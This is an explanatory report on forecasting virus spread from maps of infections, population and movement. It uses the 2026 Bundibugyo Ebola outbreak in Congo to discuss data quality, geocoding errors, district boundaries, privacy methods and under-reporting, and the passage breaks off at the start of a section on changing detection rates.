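# Forecasting virus spread with AI from maps of infections and population: data requirements and reliability

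## What a map-based epidemic forecast predicts and what it needs

A map-based epidemic forecast estimates how much an outbreak will grow and which places it will reach. Modellers build it from data on where infected people are, how many people live in each place and how people travel between places. Epidemiologists have written equations for the spread of disease since the eighteenth century. They now also use machine learning, in which a computer program learns to make predictions from past examples. Governments want these forecasts because tests, beds and staff take time to move, and the virus can spread in the meantime.

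Health officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo faced this kind of decision in May 2026. On 15 May they declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola disease with no licensed vaccine or treatment, in the north-eastern province of Ituri. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) reported 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths from the health zones of Mongbwalu, Rwampara and Bunia. A health zone is the local district of the Congolese health administration, and the country has 519. The provincial laboratory in Bunia had already run its standard Ebola test on 20 samples, and all were negative. LabMedica's *Diagnostic Gaps Complicate Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Response in Congo* explained that the early tests in Bunia targeted only the more common Zaire species of the virus, and that only Kinshasa and Goma could confirm Bundibugyo.

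WHO advised the government to move testing closer to the patients. Bunia and Mongbwalu were obvious sites because people were already dying there. According to WHO's *Decentralized testing speeds up Ebola response* (2026), the next laboratories were to go to Aru, near the Ugandan border, to Nyankunde, and to Beni and Butembo in the neighbouring province of North Kivu. Choosing well among such places requires predicting where the virus will appear and how many patients each place will then have.

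### Forecasts, nowcasts and scenarios

A growth forecast predicts how many cases, admissions or deaths a place will record by a given date. An arrival forecast predicts which places not yet affected will record cases next. Each has a forecast origin (the date it is made) and a horizon (how far ahead it extends). A modeller can be right about growth and badly wrong about arrival, or the reverse. A growth forecast for Bunia can help a laboratory planner estimate how many tests a day the machines there must handle, and an arrival forecast can help the planner decide whether Beni needs a machine.

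Arrival forecasts usually rank places. In *Population movements from Bunia, Mongbwalu and Rwampara* (2026), Flowminder, a foundation that analyses mobile-phone data, ranked health zones by the share of phone users from the three affected zones who later appeared in each. Such a ranking does not estimate how many patients any zone will have. Epistorm's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), from a modelling group at Northeastern University, gave the Ugandan town of Kasese a relative risk of 37%, meaning that an exported case, if there is one, has a 37% chance of going to Kasese. The chance that Kasese will have a case at all might be much higher or much lower, depending on how many infected people travel.

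A nowcast estimates how many cases there are today, allowing for those not yet reported. Forecasters need this estimate as a starting point. Epistorm's assessment contained something close to a nowcast. The group simulated outbreaks of many sizes and kept those that sent out about as many infected travellers as officials had detected. If officials had caught every exported case, the middle estimate was 1,047 infections as of 22 May, with a 90% range of 443 to 2,043. The official count of laboratory-confirmed cases in the country that day was 101.

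Scenario projections describe what would happen if certain assumptions held. Jason Asher, head of the forecasting centre at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told reporters that a scenario is a planning tool, not a forecast (*Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2026). *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), by Mooring, Koval and colleagues at CDC, gives an example. The researchers did not know how many people had died by 24 May, when Congo reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones, so they assumed 50, 100 or 200. They also did not know what share of patients health workers would isolate, so they tried 20%, 50%, 70% and 95%. With 50 deaths and 20% isolation, 65% of the simulated outbreaks reached 20,000 cases by 22 August. With 70% isolation, 94% stayed below 10,000.

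At the same briefing, Satish Pillai, who led CDC's Ebola response, said that actual isolation was probably towards the lower end of the range. A listener who put the two remarks together would have expected something like 20,000 cases by late August. WHO (2026) counted 5,815 confirmed cases on 26 August. That count hardly refutes the projection, because nobody had measured the share of patients in isolation, the simulations counted every infected person whether or not a laboratory would have found them, and 15% of the runs at 20% isolation ended below 10,000 cases. The weakness of a projection is that it is hard to score until somebody establishes which of its assumptions came true, whereas anyone can score a dated forecast when the date arrives.

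### Infections, cases and the speed of growth

An infection is the presence of the virus in a person, whether or not anyone notices. A case is an entry in a record. In this outbreak, a suspected case was a patient whose illness looked like Ebola disease, and a confirmed case was one with a positive laboratory test. Ascertainment is the share of infections that surveillance records as cases. Incidence can mean the number of new infections or the number of new cases in a place over a stated period, and forecasting one is different from forecasting the other.

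Early in an outbreak, the number of new infections per day tends to grow by a constant proportion each day, called the growth rate r. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by r. If daily infections double every ten days, r is 0.693 / 10 = 0.069 a day, and a place with 100 new infections a day will have 800 a day after three doublings, or 30 days. A small error in the doubling time causes a large error in the forecast. If the true doubling time is eight days, the 100 become about 1,350 over the same period, and if it is twelve days, they become about 570.

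Errors in r itself are often far larger, because forecasters estimate it from case counts. According to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), confirmed Congolese cases rose from 33 to 105 between 18 and 24 May, an apparent doubling time of 3.6 days. Extending that rate for another 30 days would have predicted about 34,000 confirmed cases by 23 June, but the actual count was still below 6,000 two months after that date. WHO advised treating the May numbers with caution because of delays, and in June it attributed part of a further jump to expanded testing (WHO, 2026). Much of the apparent speed may therefore have reflected the pace of laboratory testing rather than the spread of the virus.

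The reproduction number R is the average number of people one infected person infects. Epidemiologists write R0 for its value when everyone is susceptible, and Re for its value given existing immunity and control measures. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. R does not measure how quickly infections occur, so converting it to a growth rate r requires the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If that interval were always exactly T days, R would equal e^(rT). An outbreak that doubles every ten days would then have an R of 2 if T is ten days, and 2.8 if T is fifteen.

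R also explains why CDC's scenarios differ so much. Mooring and colleagues used a median R0 of about 2.5. If we ignore the average two-day delay before patients entered isolation, a rough calculation gives an Re of 2.0 when 20% of patients are isolated, 1.25 when 50% are, and 0.75 when 70% are. The outbreak grows in the first two cases and shrinks in the third.

### The three layers of data

| Layer | Usual sources | Spatial unit | Update frequency | Main weakness |
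|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | Line lists (tables with one row per case), laboratory results, situation reports | Health zone, or the smaller health area | Daily to weekly | Many infections never enter the record, and others enter it late |
| Residents | Censuses; gridded population maps, which estimate the residents of each small square of land | District, or a square roughly 100 m to 1 km wide | Yearly at best; censuses are often a decade or more apart | Out of date wherever people have fled or newly settled |
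| Movement | Call detail records (phone operators' billing records), airline bookings, commuting data | Phone mast, usually grouped into districts; airport | Daily for phone records, slower for the rest | Partial coverage of the population, and travel is not the same as contact |

An arrival forecast needs the number of infections, the population and the number of travellers. For example, if 500 of a town's 500,000 residents are infected, or one in a thousand, and 2,000 people travel from there to a neighbouring town each day, then on average two of those travellers will be infected, provided that infected people travel as much as everyone else.

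If surveillance has found only half of the infections, the true figure is four visitors a day. The order of the destinations does not change, because the error scales the figure for each one equally. A ranking of destinations from a single origin can therefore be correct even when the case data are too poor to forecast patient numbers. With several origins, uneven surveillance can distort the ranking too. If surveillance works well in one town and badly in another, the towns that receive travellers from the second will rank too low.

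The assumption about equal travel is also doubtful. WHO's first account of the outbreak described patients moving from Mongbwalu to Rwampara and Bunia for medical care, so some people were travelling because they were ill. Phone records cannot show this because they do not identify who is infected. Flowminder's ranking also covered only subscribers of one operator, Vodacom, and left out 63 of the 519 health zones because of poor data. Epistorm, which used airline and commuting data, warned that its sources may miss much of the informal traffic across the Ugandan border.

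In Ituri, displacement makes the layer of residents less reliable than it looks, so it is not the safest of the three. WHO put the number of displaced people in the province at 273,403 in May and about one million in August. Whether the difference comes from new flight or a different way of counting, a population map drawn before the fighting would put many of these people in villages they have left.

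### How models turn the data into a forecast

A mechanistic model represents the process of infection. CDC based its projections on one of the simplest, a branching process. Each simulation began with one infected person, who infected a random number of others after random intervals, and those people infected others in turn. The researchers simulated outbreaks until they had 500 in which the first death came by 24 April and total deaths reached the assumed figure by 24 May. They then ran these 500 forward under each level of isolation. The method needs little data because the intervals and the likely range of R0 can come from earlier Ebola outbreaks. CDC could therefore use it within weeks of the declaration. The method also lets the user change a cause, such as isolation, and see the effect. CDC's version had no map. To add one, modellers simulate an epidemic in each place and move infected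 travellers between places.

A statistical model describes the pattern in case counts without representing how the virus spreads. In an autoregressive model, the prediction for tomorrow is a weighted sum of the counts on recent days, and the modeller chooses the weights that would have best predicted past counts. For an outbreak that doubles every ten days, a single weight is enough, so tomorrow's count is 1.07 times today's. The modeller can add terms for the counts in neighbouring districts or for the number of travellers arriving from them. Such a model needs little computation and is often hard to outperform over short horizons. However, it doesn't represent the reasons growth stops, so it tends to keep predicting growth after cases have peaked.

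Machine-learning models also work from patterns, but their rule is far more flexible than a weighted sum. *SpatialEpiBench* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) sets out the task in a standard form. The input is a table X of the last 12 observations for every region and a matrix A that records which regions are linked. The output is the predicted count in every region h days or weeks later. A function with many adjustable parameters computes the output from the input. Training adjusts these parameters step by step to reduce the average error on past dates for which the answer is already known. Lyu and colleagues retrained each model every eight time steps on the latest 100 observations. Daily counts that began with the declaration on 15 May would not have filled that window until 22 August, by which time the virus was in about 60 health zones.

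These families overlap. In *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting*, Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024) put statistical and machine-learning models in one class and hybrids in another. One example of a hybrid is a neural network that is penalized during training when its predictions depart from the equations of an epidemic. They consider mechanistic models easier to explain but poor at using new kinds of data, such as internet searches or satellite images. Deep learning uses such data readily, but its predictions are hard to explain.

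### Why epidemics are hard to learn from

Many of the machine-learning models now used for epidemics began as models of road traffic. They work well on traffic, but Lyu and colleagues found that most of them do poorly on disease data. A city has a rush hour every working day, so a year of sensor readings contains some 250 examples to learn from. Weather services have decades of daily measurements. By contrast, Bundibugyo virus had caused only two known outbreaks before 2026. *Outbreak of Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) lists 149 suspected cases in Uganda in 2007 and 56 confirmed cases in Congo in 2012. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 12,550 confirmed cases for the current outbreak as of 2 December, so the two earlier outbreaks together had less than 2% as many cases.

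One remedy is to train on data from elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics* (Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues, 2025) describes large models that have trained on hundreds of billions of data points from unrelated time series and can make predictions for a new disease without further training. Such training probably helps a model predict the general shape of an epidemic curve, but it is less clear how it would help predict the effect of a road closure in Ituri. Data on other epidemics are also scarce, according to *EpiCastBench* (2026), a collection of datasets for testing forecasting models.

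People also change their behaviour when a disease spreads, and they may do so because of a forecast. An epidemic forecast can therefore alter what it predicts, whereas a weather forecast does not change the path of a storm. Families who learn that Ebola is near may stop washing their dead, which reduces transmission, or hide the sick from the authorities, which increases it. Mooring and colleagues acknowledged that CDC's model left out such changes. Including them is difficult. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) notes that different assumptions about behaviour can fit the same case counts about equally well yet imply different paths for the reproduction number.

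Infections are harder to count than traffic. A road sensor counts nearly every car as it passes, but case counts trail infections by days to weeks. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) cites evidence that this lag does the most harm near turning points, when a correct forecast would be most useful. Kraemer and colleagues add that a falling count can mean only that fewer people are getting tests. A model trained on such counts will predict future counts, including their errors. A health zone that receives a laboratory will also probably report more cases in the following weeks, even if the virus is spreading no faster there than in neighboring zones.

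## Recording where infected and exposed people are

A case passes through several steps before it appears on a map, and it can be lost or misplaced at any of them. Suppose a miner near Mongbwalu falls ill. A nurse suspects Ebola disease and records his age, the date of his first symptoms and the name of his village. A driver takes his blood sample to a laboratory. If the test is positive, a clerk adds a row for him to the line list. An analyst then converts the village name into a latitude and longitude (geocoding). Mapping software finds the health zone that contains that point, and the analyst adds up the cases in each zone by day or week. A forecasting model usually receives only these totals.

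The Congolese situation reports also give totals rather than individual patients. Global.health, a group that compiles public outbreak data, had to build its own line list largely from these reports. Its *Ebola BVD* (2026) describes the difficulties. The reports for 6 to 9 August had no health-zone figures. When the figures returned on 10 August, several days of cases and a round of corrections were recorded under one date, and a model using the file without adjustment would have treated them as a sudden surge. The curators left out an earlier report in which the zones of Ituri added up to 1,706 confirmed cases but the printed total for the province was 1,772.

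Deaths caused more trouble. If a report did not identify the patient who had died, the curators attached the death to the latest case in that zone with no known outcome. If they had no date of death, they used the date of the report. These rules are sensible for keeping a count, but estimates from the file of how long patients survive after diagnosis would partly reflect the rules. Some deaths in treatment centres had no health zone, and officials listed them as *à ventiler* ("to be assigned"). Ituri had 250 of these by 23 August, according to WHO's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), compared with 2,680 confirmed deaths in the whole country. When officials assigned them to zones at the end of October, the zone totals jumped again.

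Analysts can correct some of these problems. *Renewed Confirmed-Case Reporting in Health Zones* (2026), a study of zones where cases had stopped and then resumed, had to reconcile five table formats in the national reports. When a zone's cumulative total fell, the study treated the fall as a correction, not as a negative number of new cases. It then compared the next total with the last valid one before the fall, so that a return to the earlier figure would not count as an outbreak.

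### Turning an address into a position

Geocoding software compares an address with a reference list of streets or place names and returns the coordinates of the best match. The match rate is the share of records it can match. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, the rate was 99.9% for 520,223 COVID-19 cases, according to *The detection paradox*, and the failures included entries such as "Homeless, Miami". *Geocoding cryptosporidiosis cases in Ireland (2008–2017)* reports that a first automated pass located 80.7% of cases of a parasitic gut infection, and that matching the rest by hand raised this to 92.1%. In São Paulo, only 55–56% of hospital records could be located in *Climate and air pollution are associated with pediatric respiratory hospitalizations*, because 41–42% had incomplete addresses, a problem that better software could have done little to fix.

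Geocoding can also put an address in the wrong place. According to *Beyond Usual Geographical Scales of Analysis*, reviews have found typical errors of 25 to 614 metres, but one rural address in ten is off by more than 1.5 kilometres. *Accuracy of residential geocoding in the Agricultural Health Study* compared geocoded positions in Iowa with the rooftops of the houses and found that 89% of non-rural addresses were within 100 metres, but only 34% of rural ones were. In *A data pipeline for secure extraction and sharing of social determinants of health*, two geocoding programs disagreed on the small census area for 6.2% of metropolitan addresses and 13.0% of rural ones.

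Where streets have no names, analysts must match cases to villages, and the main problem is spelling. *Protocol for geolocating rural villages of women in Liberia* describes logbooks from five maternity homes that contained 341 village names, which health workers reduced to 190 villages by reconciling variant spellings. Matching identical spellings against an existing list located the home villages of 65.9% of the women, and searching two online maps raised this to 93.7%. The 72 villages that remained unlocated were home to only about two of the women each, so they hardly affected the overall match rate. Such gaps would do more harm to a forecast of a virus's arrival in new places, because a newly affected place has only one or two cases.

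*Effects of georeferencing effort on mapping monkeypox case distributions and transmission risk* (Lash, Carroll and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of locating 231 places with recorded cases of monkeypox (now mpox) between 1970 and 1986, 220 of them in Congo. An automated service located 30% of the places. A researcher who knew African geography spent 5 to 30 minutes on each place and located 50%. The team then went back to the original case forms and detailed topographic maps, and located 46%.

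The archival search, the most laborious method, therefore matched fewer places than the quicker manual search but was probably more accurate. The original spreadsheet listed three places in the province of Haut-Zaïre, which included present-day Ituri. The automated service put eight there, the quick manual search nine and the archival search two. The extra villages presumably belonged to other provinces and shared a name with somewhere in Haut-Zaïre. Lash and colleagues also used the positions to map environmental risk, and less careful geocoding made much smaller areas of the Sahel and the rim of the Congo Basin appear suitable for transmission. A high match rate is therefore poor evidence of a good map. Recording a radius of uncertainty for each position is more useful, and this team discarded every place whose radius exceeded 10 kilometres.

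Location errors matter more when the units on the map are small. In rural western Kenya, *Validation of three geolocation strategies for health-facility attendees* located patients by the name of the head of their family compound. Of the patients it matched, 72.9% were placed within 250 metres of the right location, and the wrong matches were off by a median of 4.4 kilometres. An average Congolese health zone covers about 4,500 square kilometres. If cases were spread evenly over a square of that area, an error of 4.4 kilometres in a random direction would move about 8% of them outside it. On a grid of one-kilometre squares, the same error would put every case in the wrong square. For a map of health zones, confusion between villages with the same name and records that never reach the map are therefore bigger problems.

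### Where the missing records cluster

Missing records are rarely a random sample, so a forecaster can't safely ignore them. Oliver, Matthews and colleagues (2005), in *Geographic bias related to geocoding in epidemiologic studies*, tried to assign 35,666 cases of prostate cancer in Virginia to census tracts and succeeded with 74%. They matched about 94% of street addresses but none of the rural delivery routes or post-office boxes. In some areas, the share of missing cases reached 95%. Among the most rural counties, this share was higher where more residents were over 64 or had not finished high school.

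Every record included a county, so the researchers could draw the county map twice, once with all the cases and once with only the geocoded ones. For 1990–94, the full data produced six clusters of high incidence and the reduced data produced fourteen. The researchers call this cartographic confounding, meaning that the map reflects whatever determines who has a usable address, as well as the disease. The comparison suggests remedying this by mapping at the finest level that every record includes, even if the modeller would prefer more detail.

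People in informal settlements can be mapped to the wrong place. *High prevalence of Staphylococcus aureus and methicillin-resistant S. aureus colonization among healthy children* mapped about 70% of children's addresses in Niterói, Brazil, but many residents of informal settlements appeared just outside the settlement, where they received their mail. This error is harder to notice than a missing record because the software reports the address as successfully mapped, even though the case has moved from a crowded settlement to the street next to it.

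Not every study finds a bias against poorer places. *A cross-sectional ecological analysis of international and sub-national health inequalities* found no clear link between deprivation and geocoding success in Lagos State or in Ghana's Eastern Region, though it looked up schools and health facilities, which are easier to find than homes. In Rio de Janeiro, *Analysis of the spatial distribution of dengue cases* (Carvalho, Magalhães and Medronho, 2017) could not geocode 41% of ordinary dengue cases but only 17% of severe ones, probably because staff fill in the forms more carefully for very sick patients. As an experiment, the researchers removed a similar share of the severe cases, found the same hotspots, and concluded that the losses were even across the city. This supports the map of severe cases but doesn't show where the missing ordinary patients lived.

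### One patient, several places

On 6 October 2026, Kenya announced its first case of the outbreak. According to Global.health, the patient was a Kenyan living in Congo who fell ill about a month earlier and went to several hospitals there. He travelled by road to Kampala, flew to Nairobi on 3 October and died two days later. Two Kenyan laboratories then found the virus. The outbreak table counts him under Kenya, although he almost certainly caught the virus elsewhere.

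A case can be mapped to the patient's home, the place of infection, the clinic or the laboratory, and each location has a different use. Hospital managers need the clinic to plan how many beds to prepare, while teams looking for the source need the place of infection. Suppose ten people catch the virus in a mining zone and six of them travel to a hospital in town. A map by clinic shows four cases at the mine and six in town. A model trained on this map will predict that more infected travellers leave the town than the mine, so it will rank the town's neighbours too high. It will also count journeys to hospital as spread of the virus. A map by laboratory is worse, because cases will seem to appear wherever a laboratory installs a testing machine.

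Recording patients at their home addresses is the usual compromise. *Space and space-time distributions of dengue in a hyper-endemic urban space* notes that Colombia's national system registers dengue patients at home even though they may have caught the virus elsewhere. Travel history can also matter. On 7 October 2026, a woman in Nigeria developed symptoms of Bundibugyo virus disease, four days after arriving there. She had recently been in Uganda, where officials had marked the end of an outbreak in August. Investigators were still looking for the source of her infection in November, but her travel history was a possible clue to undetected spread in Uganda, which was reporting no cases. A table that listed only one case in Nigeria would omit this clue.

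Zhang, Ren and Shi (2022), in *Influences of Differentiated Residence and Workplace Location*, split each dengue case in Guangzhou between the patient's home and workplace when they had both addresses. They based the split on the number of other cases within one kilometre of each address during the previous 14 days. A patient with three earlier cases near work and one near home would count as three quarters of a case at work and one quarter at home. This added early-outbreak neighbourhoods in Tianhe district and hotspots in Liwan, but most hotspots stayed the same.

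The method has two weaknesses. Only 20% of the records had a work address, although more than half of the local patients had occupations that suggested commuting. The weights also favour places that already have cases, so the method itself adds some clustering. For Ebola disease, work addresses would be especially useful for health workers, who accounted for 155 of the confirmed Congolese cases by 23 August. Their home village could be a poor guide to where they were infected.

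### Suspected cases and contacts

Suspected cases are the most direct source of information about who may be infected before a laboratory confirms it. During the week to 22 August, Congolese surveillance teams received between 1,067 and 1,904 alerts a day. Laboratories tested 3,435 specimens over a similar seven days, and 21.2% were positive, according to WHO. The low share is unsurprising because malaria begins with much the same fever and headache. A map of suspected cases partly reflects other illnesses and people's willingness to report them.

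Suspected cases could still help, because they are recorded before laboratory results. If 20% of them reliably turned out to be infected, a forecaster could estimate infections by dividing the count by five. But if the share in one zone rises from 10% to 30% while the count stays the same, the number of infections among suspected cases triples. Forecasters who relied on public data could hardly check whether suspected cases were useful in 2026, because the situation reports stopped listing them by health zone after 27 May.

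On 23 August, Congo had 22,015 contacts (people who have been near a patient) under follow-up. Laboratories had confirmed 1,782 cases in the preceding three weeks, about as long as tracers follow each contact. So even if every new patient had come from the list, only about one contact in twelve would have become a case. The length of the list also depends on how hard the tracers work. They saw 95% of known contacts in Tshopo, but 64% in Haut-Uélé, where confirmed cases had more than doubled in three weeks. A model that takes a short contact list as a sign of low exposure would tend to overlook places like Haut-Uélé. Contact records are probably more useful for estimating the time between one infection and the next, which a mechanistic model needs, than for counting likely patients.

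Screening travellers produced even fewer leads. Health workers checked between about 248,000 and 319,000 travellers a day, and from 17 to 22 August they found 28 people who needed investigation. That is too few to show much about which roads the virus is spreading along. Temperature checks also miss infected travellers who have no symptoms.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps used Bluetooth signals between phones to automatically warn users who had spent time near somebody who later tested positive. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated that only about 6% of the people notified by the app in England and Wales went on to have symptoms and test positive, which was close to the rate for contacts traced by hand. Bluetooth also measures distance poorly and takes no account of walls between flats.

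The system that Apple and Google built for exposure-alert apps barred them from collecting location data, so the alerts could not be mapped. *Global approaches to infectious disease surveillance and modeling* (2026) proposes running small simulations on phones, so that forecasters could learn from data about contacts between people without collecting it. Current apps do not support this, and there is little evidence yet that exposure alerts improve forecasts of where a disease will spread.

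### Google Flu Trends and its successors

People often search for their symptoms before they see a doctor. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used these searches to estimate how much influenza there was in each part of the United States. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) compared 50 million common searches with CDC records of doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that fitted best. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures on data not used to build the model, and were available one to two weeks earlier.

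Google Flu Trends then underestimated the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which came outside the usual season. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that, after a revision, the service's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011, at one point by a factor of two. Google had chosen among 50 million search terms to fit only 1,152 data points, and with that many candidates, some will match by accident. For instance, searches about high-school basketball follow the flu season rather well because both happen in winter. News coverage probably added to the error by prompting healthy people to search, and Google's changes to its search engine altered what people typed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

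Google Flu Trends failed largely because of its method, since the searches did contain information. Lazer and colleagues measured its average error as 0.486 percentage points of doctor visits. A projection from CDC's own delayed reports had an error of 0.311, and adding Google Flu Trends to that projection reduced the error to 0.232. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) also combined the two sources in a model called ARGO. It used up to a year of past flu reports along with the searches and recalculated its weights every week, so that a search term would lose influence if it stopped being informative. ARGO was considerably more accurate than Google Flu Trends.

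In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) added one extra signal at a time to a simple model based on past case counts. Internet searches, symptom surveys and insurance claims each improved its overall accuracy. Most of the gains came when cases were flat or falling, although searches seemed to help during rises too. The gains were modest, and they came from a country with high internet use.

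Social-media posts have similar strengths and weaknesses. In *Can AI predict the next disease outbreak before authorities become aware?* (2026), Bernd Resch of IT:U, an Austrian university, says that posts about symptoms show an upward curve 10 to 14 days before official statistics do. He says the official statistics are also delayed by 10 to 14 days, so the system would mainly estimate current infections rather than predict future ones. The announcement gives no error rates. Resch also says that the method needs many posts with known locations, so it is more likely to work in Vienna than in a mining camp in Ituri. The team has tested it on malaria in Congo, but malaria is common there, whereas a new outbreak begins with very few people who could post about it.

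Laboratories can measure the concentration of viral genetic material in sewage. These measurements include people who never seek a test, and they do not depend on anyone's behaviour online. A positive sample is weak evidence of a new local infection, because the virus may come from a visitor or from somebody who has recovered but still sheds it. In New Haven, Connecticut, Peccia, Zulli and colleagues (2020) found that the coronavirus signal in sewage sludge came six to eight days ahead of test results by the date officials reported them. The lead was no more than two days by the date patients gave their samples, so most of it came from reporting delays. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) later used wastewater from 159 US counties to predict weekly hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead. For the coming week, the average error was about four to six patients per 100,000 residents. A sewage sample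 covers everyone connected to the sewer, but the area served seldom matches a health district. The method is of little use where there are no sewers.

### How boundaries create and remove hotspots

After cases are located, someone must choose the districts in which to count them. This choice can alter the result even if every record is perfect, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. For example, six villages along a road, A to F, might each have 10,000 residents and have 0, 4, 20, 20, 4 and 0 cases respectively. The health ministry sends a team to any district with more than 15 cases per 10,000 residents. If the districts are AB, CD and EF, the ministry sends a team to CD, which has 20 cases per 10,000, but if they are ABC and DEF, it sends no team because each has only 8.

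| Districts | Cases per 10,000 residents | Where the team goes |
|---|---|---|
| Each village separately | 0, 4, 20, 20, 4, 0 | C and D |
| AB, CD, EF | 2, 20, 2 | CD |
| A, BC, DE, F | 0, 12, 12, 0 | Nowhere |
| ABC, DEF | 8, 8 | Nowhere |

The hotspot is missing from the last row even though nobody has moved or recovered, so a model trained on that row could not learn that the outbreak is concentrated in the middle of the road.

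Confirmed cases in Ituri province fell by 13.4% between the three weeks to 2 August and the three weeks to 23 August. Over the same period, they rose from 33 to 63 in the Bambu health zone and from 55 to 92 in Mangala, according to WHO. A forecaster with only provincial totals would have expected a decline in both zones, so it is a concern that the national reports omitted the health-zone table on some days.

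In very small districts, chance dominates the case counts. If each of the 519 Congolese health zones averaged one case a week, random variation would give about 42 of them three or more cases in a given week and about 190 of them none. A map-maker could easily mistake those 42 for hotspots. *Spatial analysis of tuberculosis cure in primary care in Rio de Janeiro* describes the same difficulty with census tracts, many of which have no cases of a rare disease. Modellers often use data from neighbouring areas to make the estimates more stable, but this also makes a real local outbreak look weaker and more widespread than it is.

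Missing data can be mistaken for an effect of boundaries. Oliver and colleagues found that income and urban status were associated with prostate cancer in Virginia when they analysed census tracts, but not when they analysed counties. The association returned when they repeated the county analysis with only the cases they had geocoded, so the missing rural cases had produced it, not the boundaries.

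Boundaries also change over time, and if a village is transferred between districts, a model will treat the change as a fall in one district and a rise in the other. *Determinants of tuberculosis transmission and treatment abandonment in Fortaleza, Brazil* redrew the city's neighbourhoods as 117 units that stayed constant from 2007 to 2014. The definition of neighbouring districts also matters. In *Renewed Confirmed-Case Reporting in Health Zones*, the Mambasa zone bordered a zone with recent cases but counted as distant when closeness was defined as 100 kilometres between zone centres, while Goma had no such neighbour but counted as close. A model given a table of linked regions would start from different assumptions about the two zones depending on which definition its builder chose.

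The health zone is a reasonable default for the Congolese outbreak, because officials organise much of the response by zone and most cases have one on record. Where a line list includes villages, it is better to store each case's village and group the cases into larger areas last, so that the modeller can check whether a hotspot still appears under different boundaries.

### What privacy protection costs

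A village name, an age and a date may be enough for neighbours to recognise an Ebola patient, and the family may then face stigma. Phone locations are even more revealing. In *Unique in the Crowd*, De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of records from 1.5 million phone users with the names removed. Four points, each giving the hour and the nearest mast, were enough to single out 95% of the users. Anyone who knew where a person had been on four occasions could probably find the rest of that person's movements. Making the data ten times coarser reduced the share of users who could be singled out by only about a fifth.

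Publishing averages avoids releasing individual traces. Flowminder (2026) followed an anonymised cohort of subscribers who had been in the affected zones between 4 and 17 May, and reported the average number of days cohort members spent in each of the other zones. These averages don't show how many people travelled. The same average could come from one person staying in Beni for ten days or ten people each visiting for a day, and a group of ten is more likely to include someone infected.

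Health agencies also often suppress small counts, for example by publishing "fewer than five" in place of the number. This has little effect on the data for Bunia, which had 384 confirmed cases in the three weeks to 23 August. But it can hide the first case in any newly affected zone, which is the event that a model forecasting the virus's arrival is supposed to predict. A forecaster may also enter the suppressed count as zero by mistake. A related rule, k-anonymity, requires that each record be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. The record of a lone patient in a remote zone can meet this rule only if the agency merges the zone with others or makes the age and date less precise.

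Some agencies move each position by a random distance before releasing it. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which interview households in many poorer countries, shift urban locations by up to two kilometres and most rural ones by up to five. On a one-kilometre grid, this puts most rural positions in the wrong cell. On a map of health zones, using the same square zone as before, an average shift of 2.5 kilometres would move about 5% of cases into the wrong zone. The agency can prevent this by keeping each point inside its zone.

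Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from a published figure. The agency adds random noise to each count, and a parameter called epsilon sets the amount. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy but adds more noise. In the common version for counts, the average error is 1 divided by epsilon, so an epsilon of 0.5 gives an average error of two cases. That is less than 1% of a count of 300 but two thirds of a count of three. Like suppression, the noise does the most damage to data from places where an outbreak is just beginning.

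Federated analysis leaves the records with their holders. Three hospitals could each estimate the incubation period from their own patients and send only the estimate and its uncertainty to a coordinator, who would give more weight to the more certain estimates. In federated learning, a central computer sends a model to each site, and each site trains it on its own records and returns the changes. *Global approaches to infectious disease surveillance and modeling* cites a network of more than 450 health databases, covering nearly 8% of the world's population, that already runs coordinated studies with limited sharing of records. According to the paper, use in outbreak modelling has been limited.

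For a simple average, the loss of accuracy can be very small. It grows when the sites differ, because a model that fits patients in a city hospital may do badly in a rural clinic, and the coordinator cannot inspect the records to find out why. All the sites must also use the same definitions. Patients who move create a further problem for a map. If a man falls ill in Mongbwalu and dies in Bunia, each hospital holds only part of his history, and the coordinator may count him twice unless the hospitals can match their records without revealing his name.

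## Correcting for cases that are missed or reported late

Even if every address on a line list is right, the list leaves out infections that nobody recorded and recent cases that have not reached it yet. Both gaps affect estimates of how fast an outbreak is growing. The simplest way to write the problem is:

reported cases on day t = a(t) × infections on day t − d

Here a is ascertainment, the share of infections recorded by surveillance, and d is the delay between infection and report. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) uses a fuller version in which the delay varies between people, so each day's reports include infections from many earlier days. It also cites an estimate that ascertainment of COVID-19 was 13% up to September 2020.

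Missed infections do not distort the growth rate if the share reported stays constant. If surveillance always records 13% of infections, reported cases double as fast as infections do. A constant reporting delay doesn't change the growth rate either, but it makes the count out of date. If infections double every ten days and reports take ten days, today's new infections are twice the number estimated from today's reports.

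### When detection changes

Reported cases are a product, so their growth rate is a sum:

observed growth rate = true growth rate + growth rate of ascertainment

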